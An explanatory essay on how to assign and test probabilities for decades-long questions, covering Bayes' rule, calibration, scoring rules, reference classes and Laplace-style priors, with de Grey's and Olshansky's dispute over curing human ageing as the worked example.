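# How to set probabilities on long-horizon engineering questions when experts disagree, with ageing as the main example

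## Probabilities for questions that take decades to answer

The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects medicine to reach *longevity escape velocity*, the point at which remaining life expectancy grows by at least a year for each year that passes, by about 2032. *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'* (Gefen, 2026) reports his forecast, along with the view of many experts that he is too optimistic about biology. S. Jay Olshansky, an epidemiologist who studies mortality, calls the idea "voodoo demography", according to a Ukrainian news report, 24 Канал's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо* (2026). He and his colleagues think radical life extension is unlikely this century unless researchers find a way to slow biological ageing substantially.

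Nobody can check Olshansky's view for decades. Until then, research funders, pension planners and people saving for old age have to act on some estimate, and "unlikely" is too vague to guide them. Statisticians, philosophers and forecasters have developed methods for assigning probabilities to such questions, updating those probabilities as evidence arrives, and scoring the people who give them. These methods work best when answers come quickly, so they work much less well for long-range engineering questions.

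### Credence, odds and Bayes' rule

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. The *odds* of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.25 gives odds of 0.25 to 0.75, or 1 to 3. Odds of a to b correspond to a credence of a / (a + b).

Credences must lie between 0 and 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of the credences in each. The philosopher Alan Hájek sets out these rules in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), along with the usual formula for *conditional* probability, the probability of one thing given another: P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B). The rules don't determine a person's initial credences, so two people can follow them perfectly and still disagree.

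They do settle how a number should change. Call the credence that a person holds before taking a piece of evidence into account the *prior*, and the credence afterwards the *posterior*. Write H for the claim and E for the evidence. The conditional-probability formula gives two lines:

P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

P(not-H given E) = P(not-H and E) / P(E)

Divide the upper line by the lower one and P(E) cancels. By the same formula, P(H and E) equals P(H) × P(E given H), and likewise for not-H. Substituting these leaves

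P(H given E) / P(not-H given E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)]

or, in words, posterior odds = prior odds × *likelihood ratio*. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. This is Bayes' rule in odds form.

Suppose one weld in twenty at a shipyard has a hidden flaw, and an ultrasound scanner flags 90 percent of flawed welds and 6 percent of sound ones. For a flagged weld, the prior odds of a flaw are 1 to 19 and the likelihood ratio is 90/6 = 15, so the posterior odds are 15 to 19, a probability of 44 percent. Counting welds gives the same answer, because out of 1,000 welds the scanner flags 45 of the 50 flawed ones and 57 of the 950 sound ones, and 45 out of 102 is 44 percent. Even with a good scanner, a flagged weld is more likely sound than flawed, because sound welds are so much more common.

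Suppose a second scan flags the weld again. If the two scans err independently, the inspector multiplies by 15 again and gets 225 to 19, or 92 percent. But if the scanner flagged the weld because of a harmless quirk in its shape, it will do so every time, and the inspector learns almost nothing from the second scan. The same problem arises with news about ageing. Business Today (2026), Hopewell (2026), in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*, and Gefen all covered Kurzweil's forecast within about two weeks of one another, so a reader who updates on each article counts one man's opinion three times.

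### Calibration and the Brier score

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often such claims turn out true. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20 percent to each of a hundred claims, about twenty of them come true. Scott Alexander reports in his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that people who often use probabilities are frequently well calibrated, and that when the best of them give events a 23 percent chance, those events happen closer to 23 percent of the time than to 20.

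But calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains one day in five, a forecaster who says "20 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A *scoring rule* also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. The best known is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better.

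Stated 80 percent, event happened: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

Stated 80 percent, event did not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A forecaster who says 20 percent every morning has an average Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. A rival who says 40 percent on half the mornings and 0 on the other half, and is calibrated in both groups, averages 0.12. Forecasters also do best by reporting what they believe, because someone who has credence q and announces p has an expected score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q.

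### What makes a question hard to test

A daily weather forecaster can check a thousand predictions against what happened in under three years, but someone who gives a probability that doctors will control human ageing by 2100 has only one prediction to check and may have to wait until 2100 to do so.

Ageing adds its own delay. According to 24 Канал, Olshansky argues that if a treatment promises twenty extra years, researchers need evidence that people actually lived those years. Promising methods could appear by 2029, but confirming that they work could still take decades, so a forecast might come true well before anyone could know it.

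A single result also provides little evidence about which forecaster is better. Suppose a sceptic gives control of ageing by 2100 a probability of 10 percent and an optimist gives it 60 percent. If ageing is not under control by 2100, the sceptic will have assigned 90 percent to the actual outcome and the optimist 40 percent, a likelihood ratio of 2.25 in the sceptic's favour. After seventy-four years, an onlooker who began with no preference between the two would be only 69 percent confident that the sceptic was the better judge. Ten independent questions of the same kind, all turning out the sceptic's way, would give a ratio of more than 3,000, but forecasters on long-range questions never get that many results.

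Similar cases from the past can stand in for some of the missing results. Estimators call a set of such cases a *reference class*. Car insurers have an excellent one in the accident records of similar drivers. Ageing has no direct reference class because nobody has yet brought it under control in people, and looser comparisons, such as other ambitious medical projects, resemble it only in some respects.

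The lack of feedback also explains why disagreement lasts. *Logic of subjective probability* (Vovk, 2023) discusses Jeffreys's law, which says that two forecasters who both succeed under testing must issue forecasts close to each other. So testing on elections or rainfall either brings good forecasters' probabilities together or shows that one forecaster is worse. The tests for a question about 2100 have not happened, so two experts can hold forecasts of 10 percent and 60 percent for their whole careers.

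To avoid waiting decades for outcomes, researchers have tried *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for how well they predict one another's forecasts. In trials on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, it did as well as ordinary scoring. But it can reward forecasters for sharing a mistake.

### Whether a one-off event has a probability at all

An old objection to these calculations is that they have no basis. According to EBSCO's *Mises Develops the Frequency Theory of Probability*, the mathematician Richard von Mises gave the frequency theory its first precise form in 1919. On that theory, a probability is the share of cases in which an event occurs, in the limit of an endless series of trials. We can imagine tossing a coin endlessly, but the year 2100 will come only once. Arbital's *Probability interpretations* gives the example that in June 2016 a strict frequentist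 could say nothing rigorous about the probability that Hillary Clinton would win that year's American presidential election. In Alexander's lay version of the objection, 45.11782 percent might be exactly right for balls in an urn, and anyone can check it by drawing balls. The same figure sounds absurd for a landing on Mars before 2050, and it is hard to see why a round 45 is any better.

A person can be confident to some degree about an event that happens only once, and a probability can express that confidence even though, as frequentists rightly say, no frequency lies behind the number. Hájek distinguishes three concepts that share the word "probability": how strongly evidence supports a claim, how confident a person is, and a physical tendency in things such as radium atoms. A credence is the second of these. Von Mises's frequency theory is also hard to test, because no finite run of tosses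 can confirm or refute a claim about an endless series.

Degrees of confidence are traditionally defined through betting. According to Wikipedia's *Probability interpretations*, most accounts treat a degree of belief as a disposition to gamble at certain odds. Someone whose credence in a claim is 0.25 regards 25 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. Betting also explains why credences should obey the rules of probability. Suppose someone gives 0.7 to "doctors will control ageing by 2100" and 0.5 to "they will not". He will pay 70 cents for a ticket on the first claim and 50 cents for a ticket on the second. Exactly one of the tickets will pay a dollar, so he is certain to lose 20 cents.

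The Dutch book argument shows only that a person's probabilities should be consistent. It permits assigning 0.02 to an event and 0.98 to its not happening, and it equally permits 0.9 and 0.1. A bet on ageing is also peculiar because of when it settles. A fifty-year-old who bets in 2026 that ageing will not be controlled by 2100 would be 124 at settlement, and would probably be alive then only if he had lost.

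Decisions are a better test than bets, because people have to make them whether or not anyone offers a bet. Suppose a foundation can spend $1 million on preparatory research that will be worth $40 million if therapies for ageing arrive by a given date, and nothing otherwise. If the foundation cares about average returns, it should make the grant when the probability exceeds 1/40, or 2.5 percent. Directors who turn the grant down are acting as though the probability were lower, even if they refuse on principle to name one. Their decision doesn't show how much lower, but they can't avoid taking a position on the probability of a one-off event. Two directors may agree that therapies are "very unlikely" when one means 1 percent and the other means 5. They should vote in opposite ways, but they won't discover this until they use numbers.

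A more recent objection accepts that such numbers mean something but denies that they deserve any authority. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Their subject is human extinction caused by AI, but much of the argument also applies to other distant, unprecedented events. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past cases or by deducing it from a trusted model. Both methods work for asteroid impacts, because astronomers can use physics to extrapolate from thousands of small impacts. Without either, the forecaster has only a subjective estimate, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite a months-long tournament in 2022 in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI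 by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among experienced forecasters, and few participants changed their minds.

They add that a good record on other questions can't settle whom to believe about very small probabilities either. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1 percent. If the events' true probabilities were spread evenly, it would take around a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to have a 95 percent chance of ranking the better forecaster first. It would take around a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which punishes confident errors more harshly. Much of this is due to the mix of events. If every event had a true probability of one in a thousand, about five hundred forecasts would be enough under the logarithmic score. But nobody has five hundred resolved questions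 of that kind about ageing, so a track record still can't tell us whether to believe a sceptic who says 1 percent or one who says 0.01 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about public policy, where a government owes citizens reasons for what it imposes on them. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. Alexander treats a probability as the output of reasoning and expects anyone who wants the reasons to ask for them. So both sides agree that a bare figure should not end an argument. They disagree about whether a weakly supported number does more harm than a weakly supported verbal estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think it does, because people trust quantified estimates more than qualitative ones. Since that concern is about readers, it is a good reason to publish the reasoning next to the figure but a poor reason for a person to keep her own estimate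 vague.

### What a single number leaves out

A probability of 50 percent shows how a person weighs the possibilities, but not how much she knows. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the right credence in heads is 50 percent both for a fair coin and for a coin that someone has biased in an unknown direction. Eight heads in a row should leave the credence for the fair coin unchanged. For the biased coin, if every degree of bias seemed equally likely at the start, Laplace's formula gives the probability of another head after N heads in a row as (N + 1)/(N + 2), which here is 9/10. Similarly, two people who both say 10 percent about ageing may differ in how they would respond to a single striking mouse experiment, with one changing her estimate a lot and the other hardly at all. Some writers prefer to state a range for this reason.

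Alexander goes further and says that a person with no knowledge should answer 50 percent. This is doubtful, because the answer depends on how one divides the possibilities. Equal shares give 50 percent if the options are control of ageing this century and no control this century, but 25 percent if they are control this century, next century, later and never. Hájek describes the same problem with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The chance that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on whether one spreads probability evenly over length, face area or volume. A starting probability for ageing therefore has to come from things people know, beginning with what would count as bringing ageing under control.

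## What "curing ageing" would mean, and what each side predicts

A person who gives "curing ageing" a credence of 20 percent hasn't yet said anything that could turn out true or false. She may be thinking of a treatment that makes a 70-year-old's arteries young again, or of pension tables in 2100. Writers on the subject also slide between four claims that deserve quite different probabilities:

- The possibility claim: no law of nature prevents medicine from bringing human ageing under control.
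- The dated claim: medicine does so by a stated year, such as 2100.
- The funded claim: medicine does so by that year if research receives a stated amount of money.
- The population claim: by that year, the treatments have changed the life expectancy of a whole country.

Suppose she is 95 percent sure of the possibility claim. She thinks control by 2100 has a 40 percent chance with generous funding and a 10 percent chance without it, and she gives generous funding a 25 percent chance. Her credence in the dated claim must then be 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 17.5 percent. If she also thinks that treatments, once they exist, have a two-in-three chance of reaching most people in some country by 2100, her credence in the population claim is about 12 percent. She can therefore consistently answer a question about "curing ageing" with 95, 40, 17.5 or 12 percent, depending on which claim the question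 means.

### De Grey's escape-velocity argument

The boldest predictions depend on an argument that the biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey made in *Escape Velocity* (PLoS Biology, 2004). It starts from the observation that, at the ages when most people die, the yearly risk of death rises by about 10 percent with each year of age. At that rate, a person with a 1 percent chance of dying within the year at 60 would have about a 17 percent chance at 90.

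Medical progress pushes the other way. Suppose the death rate at every age falls by a fraction f each year. A woman who grows a year older moves to an age with a 10 percent higher risk, but by the time she gets there progress has cut the risk at that age. So

risk next year = risk this year × 1.10 × (1 − f)

De Grey complained that other writers never asked what would happen if f were more than 2 percent. At 2 percent, the 60-year-old's risk of dying still climbs by 7.8 percent a year and reaches 9.5 percent at 90. At 10 percent, the two effects roughly cancel, and her risk at 90 is about 0.7 percent, slightly below the 1 percent she faced at 60. Her remaining life expectancy no longer shrinks, because next year's 61-year-olds have the prospects of this year's 60-year-olds. De Grey called this rate of progress "actuarial escape velocity" and compared it to jet propulsion that rescues someone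 who has jumped off a cliff. It is the same idea as longevity escape velocity, because the yearly gain at each age offsets the year each person has lived. Someone whose risk stayed at 1 percent would live another hundred years on average.

Cutting every death rate by a tenth every year would be very hard, but de Grey argues that the first treatments need not be very good. He reckoned that if they lengthened healthy life by 30 percent, their first users would gain another twenty years, in which researchers could develop treatments that added another 30 percent, and so on. People who got the first treatments only just in time would probably live 20 to 30 years longer than their parents, he thought, while people a little younger would never become frail. This is why he claimed that the first 1,000-year-old is probably only five to ten years younger than the first 150-year-old.

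He expected these treatments to repair the damage of ageing rather than slow its build-up. His plan, SENS (Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence), lists seven kinds of damage: loss of cells, cancer-causing mutations, mutations in mitochondria (the structures that supply cells with energy), senescent cells (which have stopped dividing but linger), stiffening of the material between cells, waste inside cells, and waste outside them. Whether the list is complete is a separate biological question.

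The arithmetic of the argument is sound. Its weak points are the assumptions that treatments that add twenty years of life will arrive at all, and that each new generation of them will come before the benefit of the last runs out. De Grey said the conclusion holds only if progress continues indefinitely and everyone has access. Thirty years at his rate would leave death rates at about 4 percent of their starting level.

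### The demographic case

In 1990 Olshansky argued that average life expectancy was "highly unlikely" to pass 85, and in 2024 he and his colleagues tested that forecast in a Nature Aging paper. They examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Italy, Switzerland, Sweden, Spain, Hong Kong and the United States, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. Life expectancy in developed countries rose by about three years a decade for most of the twentieth century. Since 1990 the longest-lived populations have gained six and a half years, or a little over two years a decade, according to *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, a summary from Olshansky's university, UIC. Gains slowed almost everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong.

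In Hong Kong, which has the longest-lived population, the researchers expect 12.8 percent of girls and 4.4 percent of boys born in 2019 to reach 100. They put the upper limit on survival to that age at 15 percent for women and 5 percent for men, according to the German sports-medicine magazine sportärztezeitung.

Olshansky likens medicine to Whac-a-Mole, with diseases as the moles, which come up faster the longer people live. De Grey's own arithmetic gives a similar result. Because the risk of death climbs 10 percent with each year of age, halving every death rate gives people the risks of someone about seven years younger, and so adds only about seven years of life. Death rates that fall by 2 percent a year add roughly a fifth of a year of life expectancy annually, which is close to the average gain since 1990. Escape velocity requires about five times that gain. Olshansky's team uses "radical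 life extension" to mean the old pace of three years a decade, so the pace they call implausible is less than a third of the one de Grey needs.

Not every demographer sees a slowdown. *Demographic Perspectives on the Rise of Longevity* (2020), an article from the Society of Actuaries, reports that life expectancy in the countries doing best each year has risen by almost 2.5 years a decade since about 1840, without a break. That measure switches to whichever countries are ahead, so a late riser such as Hong Kong can sustain the trend, whereas Olshansky's team followed the same places throughout. A separate study of 23 high-income countries supports the slowdown, finding that no generation born after 1939 will reach 100 on average, according to La Follette School of Public Affairs' *New research reveals longevity gains slowing, life expectancy of 100 unlikely*.

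Olshansky's team calls radical life extension implausible this century "unless the process of biological aging can be slowed". In *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024), which quotes this line, the molecular biologist William Mair replies that nobody deployed a strategy for slowing ageing during the three decades the team studied, and that data about the past cannot show whether the limit will be broken.

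Bayes' rule makes his point more precise. Life expectancy between 1990 and 2019 should have looked much as it did whether medicine slows ageing in 2060 or never does. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the slowdown in life expectancy gains should barely change anyone's credence that medicine will eventually control ageing. The slowdown is much stronger evidence that treating diseases one at a time, at the pace of the past thirty years, won't produce escape velocity.

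### Where the two sides part

Write S for "medicine markedly slows or repairs ageing this century" and R for "radical life extension happens this century". Then

P(R) = P(S) × P(R given S) + P(not-S) × P(R given not-S)

Olshansky's data suggest that P(R given not-S) is close to zero. De Grey has no reason to disagree, since his whole plan is to treat ageing itself. Olshansky does not seem pessimistic about S. He calls the present limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall", and Briefly's *Could humans live to 150?* quotes him as "very optimistic" about slowing biological ageing, which he thinks "will happen in our lifetime".

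That leaves P(R given S), the chance that success against ageing would lead to very much longer lives. If two people both put P(S) at 70 percent, but one puts P(R given S) at 5 percent and the other at 60 percent, their estimates of the chance of both S and R will be 3.5 percent and 42 percent. They differ only on P(R given S), and arguing about mortality tables would not address that.

De Grey was optimistic about repair, but less hopeful than many of his colleagues about merely slowing ageing. Some of them hoped that drugs imitating a low-calorie diet would lengthen human life by nearly the same proportion as in rodents, and 20 percent was a common guess. He argued that long-lived species gain little more time, in absolute terms, than short-lived ones.

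Neither side denies the possibility claim. The funded claim is hardly in dispute, because only de Grey put a figure on it. He gave his mouse milestone a high probability of being met within ten years if funding reached perhaps $100 million a year. On the dated claim, the two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests, since de Grey allowed in 2004 that treatments for people could be a hundred years away, which is after 2100. They disagree most about the population claim, but even there, Olshansky's figures describe whole countries, while part of de Grey's argument is about the lifespan of the luckiest people.

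Other scientists fall between the two sides. In *Will we ever achieve immortality?* (Scientific American, October 2026), the Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan points out that mayflies may live for days and Greenland sharks for centuries, although both are made of the same chemical building blocks, so lifespan is not fixed. Evolution sets it by trading upkeep against growth and reproduction. Some genes that promote growth or prevent cancer in youth contribute to ageing later, a pattern biologists call *antagonistic pleiotropy*. The variation in lifespan between species supports the claim that curing ageing is possible, but these genes suggest why progress may be slow, since a drug that blocked one might bring back the harm the gene prevents. Jeanne Calment, who had the longest documented life, died in 1997 at 122, and Ramakrishnan thinks that living much longer would require altering the biology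 of ageing itself. He told the NZ Herald that no scientific law forbids this, but he put it in the same category as colonising Mars.

The science writer Andrew Steele is more hopeful. In *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)* (BBC Science Focus, 2026), he argues that treatments need only arrive in time for whatever would kill a person next. A child of the 1950s might have avoided polio thanks to a new vaccine, then a heart attack thanks to statins, and lived long enough to benefit from a cancer treatment of the 2020s. The average person in a rich country is about 40 and can expect to live past 80, which leaves four decades for new treatments to appear.

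By Steele's own figure, such progress adds only a couple of months of life expectancy a year, about a sixth of what escape velocity requires. His recent examples, such as a gene editor that lowers cholesterol and a personalised vaccine against melanoma, mostly treat single diseases, so they run into Olshansky's Whac-a-Mole problem.

Steele also cites AI leaders who expect much faster progress. One of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, has predicted that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. If fifty years of ordinary progress add about ten years of life, making that progress in a decade would only just reach escape velocity, provided that patients got the treatments without delay. Escape velocity would last only while progress stayed that fast.

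### Disagreements about words

Some disagreement about ageing is only about what the word means. Gladyshev, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Disagreement on foundational principles of biological aging*, surveyed people at a 2022 research conference on ageing. Nearly half of the 103 respondents were postdocs and graduate students, and most of the rest were professors and industry professionals. Asked to define ageing, about 30 percent described a loss of function over time. Others described accumulating damage, rising mortality, a biological program or a stage of development. Asked when human ageing begins, 22 percent chose the age of 20, 18 percent chose gastrulation (an early stage of the embryo) and 16.5 percent chose conception. No answer to any question in the survey received a majority.

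If both sides expect to observe the same things once they stop using a disputed word, they disagree only about the word. One survey item described a person who stops smoking and whose biological age, measured by chemical markers, then falls. Respondents split into two camps over whether this person had been "rejuvenated", and only 13 were neutral. Both camps can accept that the markers fell and agree about how long the former smoker will live. Much of their disagreement is about whether returning to normal after self-inflicted harm counts as rejuvenation.

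Another item stated that average lifespan in developed countries will rise by ten years or more in the next twenty. Opinion also split on this item, with slightly more agreement than disagreement; 28 respondents disagreed and two strongly disagreed. Agreeing on a definition of "ageing" would not reconcile the two sides, because they expect different figures in the mortality tables of the early 2040s. The optimists expect life expectancy to rise by at least half a year per year, more than double the average pace since 1990.

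The two kinds of disagreement are partly related. Respondents who called ageing a disease were more likely to expect the ten-year rise, the only significant association that Gladyshev and colleagues found between answers. Definitions also affect which treatments researchers pursue and what would count as success. A demographer would count a drug that halved death rates but left cellular damage in place as a great success, while someone who equates ageing with damage would be disappointed. *Open problems in ageing science* (Talay, Belikov and colleagues, 2025) lists the existence of fundamental ageing processes as an unsolved question. If they don't exist, "control of ageing" may have no single meaning, and a forecaster has to choose something measurable instead.

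### A bet and a forecasting question

In 2000, Olshansky and the biologist Steven Austad tried to choose something measurable. Austad bet that someone will live to 150 by the year 2150, and Olshansky bet that 130 is the upper limit of the human lifespan, according to Newswise's *Scientists Bet $500 Million on Whose Aging Theory Will Prove Best*. The 150-year-old must also be able to hold a competent conversation, according to the business newspaper Mainebiz. They estimated that their investment fund would be worth $500 million by 2150. Each had put in $150, and they later doubled the stakes, according to the Oklahoma Medical Research Foundation (OMRF).

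A 150th birthday is much easier to check than a cure for ageing, but the bet's terms match the underlying dispute only loosely. If the oldest person in 2150 is 140, Olshansky's theory will have been wrong, but nobody will have met Austad's condition. The deadline also matters, because only people born by 2000 can turn 150 by 2150. If treatments that stop ageing arrive in 2115, the youngest of those people will be 115 and nearly all the others will be dead, so Austad would probably lose even though ageing could be stopped.

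The bet also depends on whether one person reaches 150. Austad estimated that this would require average American life expectancy to rise from 79 to 103.4, so in practice his side of the bet is a claim about the population.

The forecasting site Metaculus asks when a country will first reach longevity escape velocity, defined as a "sustained increase of life expectancy of at least 1" (*When will a country reach longevity escape velocity*, 2021). The median answer from 142 forecasters was May 2054. In an earlier set of answers, the middle half ran from 2037 to 2151, and 15.8 percent of the probability fell after 2499. Part of that spread may come from the wording. The definition gives no unit for "at least 1", though the forecasters presumably read it as one year per year. It also doesn't say how long an increase must last to be "sustained", which matters because a country recovering from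 an epidemic or a war can gain more than a year of life expectancy in a single year.

The definition also doesn't specify which life expectancy it means. The OECD distinguishes *period* life expectancy, which applies one year's death rates to every age, from *cohort* life expectancy, which includes expected improvements over people's lives. For 65-year-olds in 2065, the OECD projects a difference of only 1.0 year for women and 0.7 for men. Under escape velocity, the gap would be much larger. A 40-year-old with a constant one-in-500 yearly risk of death would have a cohort expectation of about 500 more years, while the period figure would still be about 40.

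Forecasters' answers to a related question suggest that they interpret such wording differently. Asked when lifespans will grow by more than 0.75 years per year, 72 forecasters gave a median of June 2062, eight years after the median for the harder threshold of a full year per year. Taken literally, the easier threshold can't be reached later, because a country that gains a full year annually has also passed 0.75. Differences between the two groups of forecasters may explain some of the gap, but the easier question also refers to "biological lifespans" instead of life expectancy.

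A better version would name the measure, the threshold and the period. It could specify, for example, a rise of at least ten years in period life expectancy at 65 within a single decade, in a country of more than a million people. Metaculus' *When will any country have a life expectancy at birth* (2019) comes closer to this. Forecasters estimate when any country's life expectancy at birth, for both sexes together, will reach 100. Their median answer was 2062, with 34.6 percent of the probability after 2075. They can settle the question from published statistics without agreeing on what ageing is.

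## Starting from past cases

A well-worded question about ageing still needs a starting probability, and ageing has no success rate of its own to base it on. The oldest advice for such cases is to give alternatives equal probabilities if we know of no reason to expect one rather than another. The economist John Maynard Keynes named this the *principle of indifference* in 1921.

The cube factory example showed that the answer depends on how one describes the possibilities. John Norton's *Problems for Probability* discusses an older example from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If the chord starts at a corner of the triangle and every direction is equally likely, the answer is 1/3, because the long chords pass through the triangle, which takes up 60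 of the 180 degrees. If the chord crosses a given radius at right angles and every crossing point is equally likely, the answer is 1/2, because the long chords cross the inner half. If the chord's midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, the answer is 1/4. Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed.

Ageing has the same problem. Suppose we know only that controlling it will take between 50 and 200 years from the start of serious work. If every duration in that range is equally likely, the chance that it takes less than 100 years is 50/150, or one in three. But we could describe the same range as a speed, with researchers completing between 0.5 and 2 percent of the job each year. Finishing in under 100 years means going faster than 1 percent a year, which has a chance of 1/1.5, or two in three, if every speed is equally likely.

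The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to rescue the principle of indifference by requiring that an answer stay the same under every harmless rewording of the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this sometimes leaves exactly one acceptable answer, but it doesn't help here because we have no reason to think that durations are a more natural measure than speeds, or the reverse. Norton agrees that we should treat two cases alike if we have no reason to tell them apart, but denies that this means giving them equal probabilities. Someone who knows nothing about a book's cover has the same support for "red", "black" and "red or black", and no set of probabilities can express that. If he is right, complete ignorance about ageing wouldn't give us a prior, though nobody who asks about ageing is completely ignorant of it.

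### The outside view and its classes

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended starting from similar cases. Suppose engineers planning a railway tunnel add up the time for each stage and get six years. That is the *inside view*, an estimate from the details of the case. The *outside view* starts with the record of comparable tunnels. If those took 50% longer than planned, nine years is a better first guess. The engineers' total leaves out problems they haven't thought of, such as a contractor going bankrupt, but the times for past tunnels include delays from such problems.

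Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this into a procedure called *reference class forecasting*. The planner chooses a set of similar past projects, finds the spread of their outcomes, and places the new project within that spread.

The result depends on the choice of class. A life insurer could compare a 60-year-old smoker whose parents both reached 95 with all 60-year-olds, with other smokers, or with other people from long-lived families, and would get a different answer each time. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Frequentists face it directly because they define probability by a class of cases. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the other accounts of probability have their own versions of it, including the account that treats probability as a degree of belief. Someone reporting her degree of belief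 still has to decide what it should be. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, argues similarly that when doctors judge individual patients, the hard part is deciding which facts ought to constrain their degree of belief.

Hájek (2023), discussing his own longevity in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, argues that the advice to use all the relevant evidence is hard to follow, because it is unclear which evidence is relevant unless one already has some probabilities. A University of Kent blog describes a 2009 proposal by the legal scholar Edward Cheng to choose between classes with a standard model-selection criterion, which rewards a statistical model for fitting the data and penalises it for complexity. An insurer with a million customers has enough records to use this method, but nobody can use it for ageing, where the comparable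 cases are few and disputed.

A reasonable person might place ageing in any of four classes of past cases. If it is a medical project like any other, the relevant figure may be about one in ten, the share of drugs entering human trials that regulators eventually approve. If it is a disease to eradicate, the record is much worse, since smallpox is the only human disease that medicine has eradicated. If it is a declared grand challenge, the record is mixed. Americans reached the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal, and the Human Genome Project took thirteen years, but the "war on cancer" has gone on since 1971 and physicists have been promising fusion power since the 1950s. If it belongs with past promises to defeat ageing, from alchemists' elixirs to the monkey-gland grafts of the 1920s, the success rate is zero.

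None of these classes is clearly the right one. The drug figure is about single compounds, which fail or succeed within a decade or so, while a research field can replace a failed compound with another. The list of grand challenges is short and biased towards the ones people remember. Smallpox is caused by a virus that a vaccine can stop from spreading, but ageing has no such outside cause. Past promises to defeat ageing are closest in subject, but most of the people who made them knew almost nothing about cells. A record of no successes also can't justify a probability of zero, because every first success follows such a record.

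### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to believe after an unbroken run of one result. Suppose each trial has the same chance p of success, and we don't know p. Laplace treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. For a given p, the chance of m failures in a row is (1 − p)^m. Averaging over all values of p gives

P(m failures in a row) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^m dp = 1/(m + 1)

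By the same formula, the chance of m + 1 failures in a row is 1/(m + 2). Dividing this by the chance of m failures gives the probability that the next trial also fails, (m + 1)/(m + 2). The next trial therefore succeeds with probability 1/(m + 2). We would get the same answer by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real trials, then calculating the share of successes.

The rule gives absurd results for hard projects, because with m = 0 it puts the chance of success on the first trial at 50 percent. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, met this problem when he looked for a starting probability for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and no more expensively. With yearly trials counted from 1956, when AI research began as a field, Laplace's rule gives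 a 20 percent chance of success between 2020 and 2036, but it also implies a 91 percent chance of success within the first ten years. That ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, and is 99 percent with monthly trials and 83 percent with two-year trials.

Davidson's remedy was to change the imaginary observations. Instead of one success and one failure, imagine one success and N − 1 failures. The chance that the first trial succeeds is then 1/N, and after m real failures the chance for the next trial is 1/(N + m). To find the chance of success at some point in the next n trials, multiply the chances that each one fails:

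(N + m − 1)/(N + m) × (N + m)/(N + m + 1) × … × (N + m + n − 2)/(N + m + n − 1)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (N + m − 1)/(N + m + n − 1). Subtracting from 1 gives

P(success within the next n trials) = n/(N + m + n − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2, where Davidson's 64 failed years and 16 further years give 16/81, the 20 percent above. With m = 0 and n = N − 1, the formula gives one half, so choosing N amounts to choosing the median number of trials until success. Someone who picks N = 100 thinks success is as likely as not within the first 99 trials. If she switches from years to months, she can pick a larger N to keep the same median, and her forecasts hardly change. Davidson calls the result a *semi-informative prior*, because a little knowledge about similar projects goes into N.

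### The numbers for ageing

In the comments on Davidson's post *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, a reader suggested applying his method to longevity escape velocity, and Davidson agreed that it isn't limited to AGI. A natural starting point is 2002, when de Grey and several colleagues first published the SENS proposal. If each year is one trial, 2003 to 2026 are 24 failed trials, and there will be 41 more trials by the end of 2067.

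| N | Median wait, counted from 2002 | Chance of success by the end of 2067 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 62% |
| 50 | 49 years | 36% |
| 100 | 99 years | 25% |
| 300 | 299 years | 11% |
| 1,000 | 999 years | 4% |

The forecast depends almost entirely on N, which forecasters have to estimate from past cases. Davidson listed several reference classes, worked out what each implied about N, and weighted them by relevance. He thought the most relevant class for AGI was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He found 11 successful examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. For ageing, a 75-year median gives N = 76 and a 29 percent chance by 2067. But a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, so he also used a more conservative value, N = 300.

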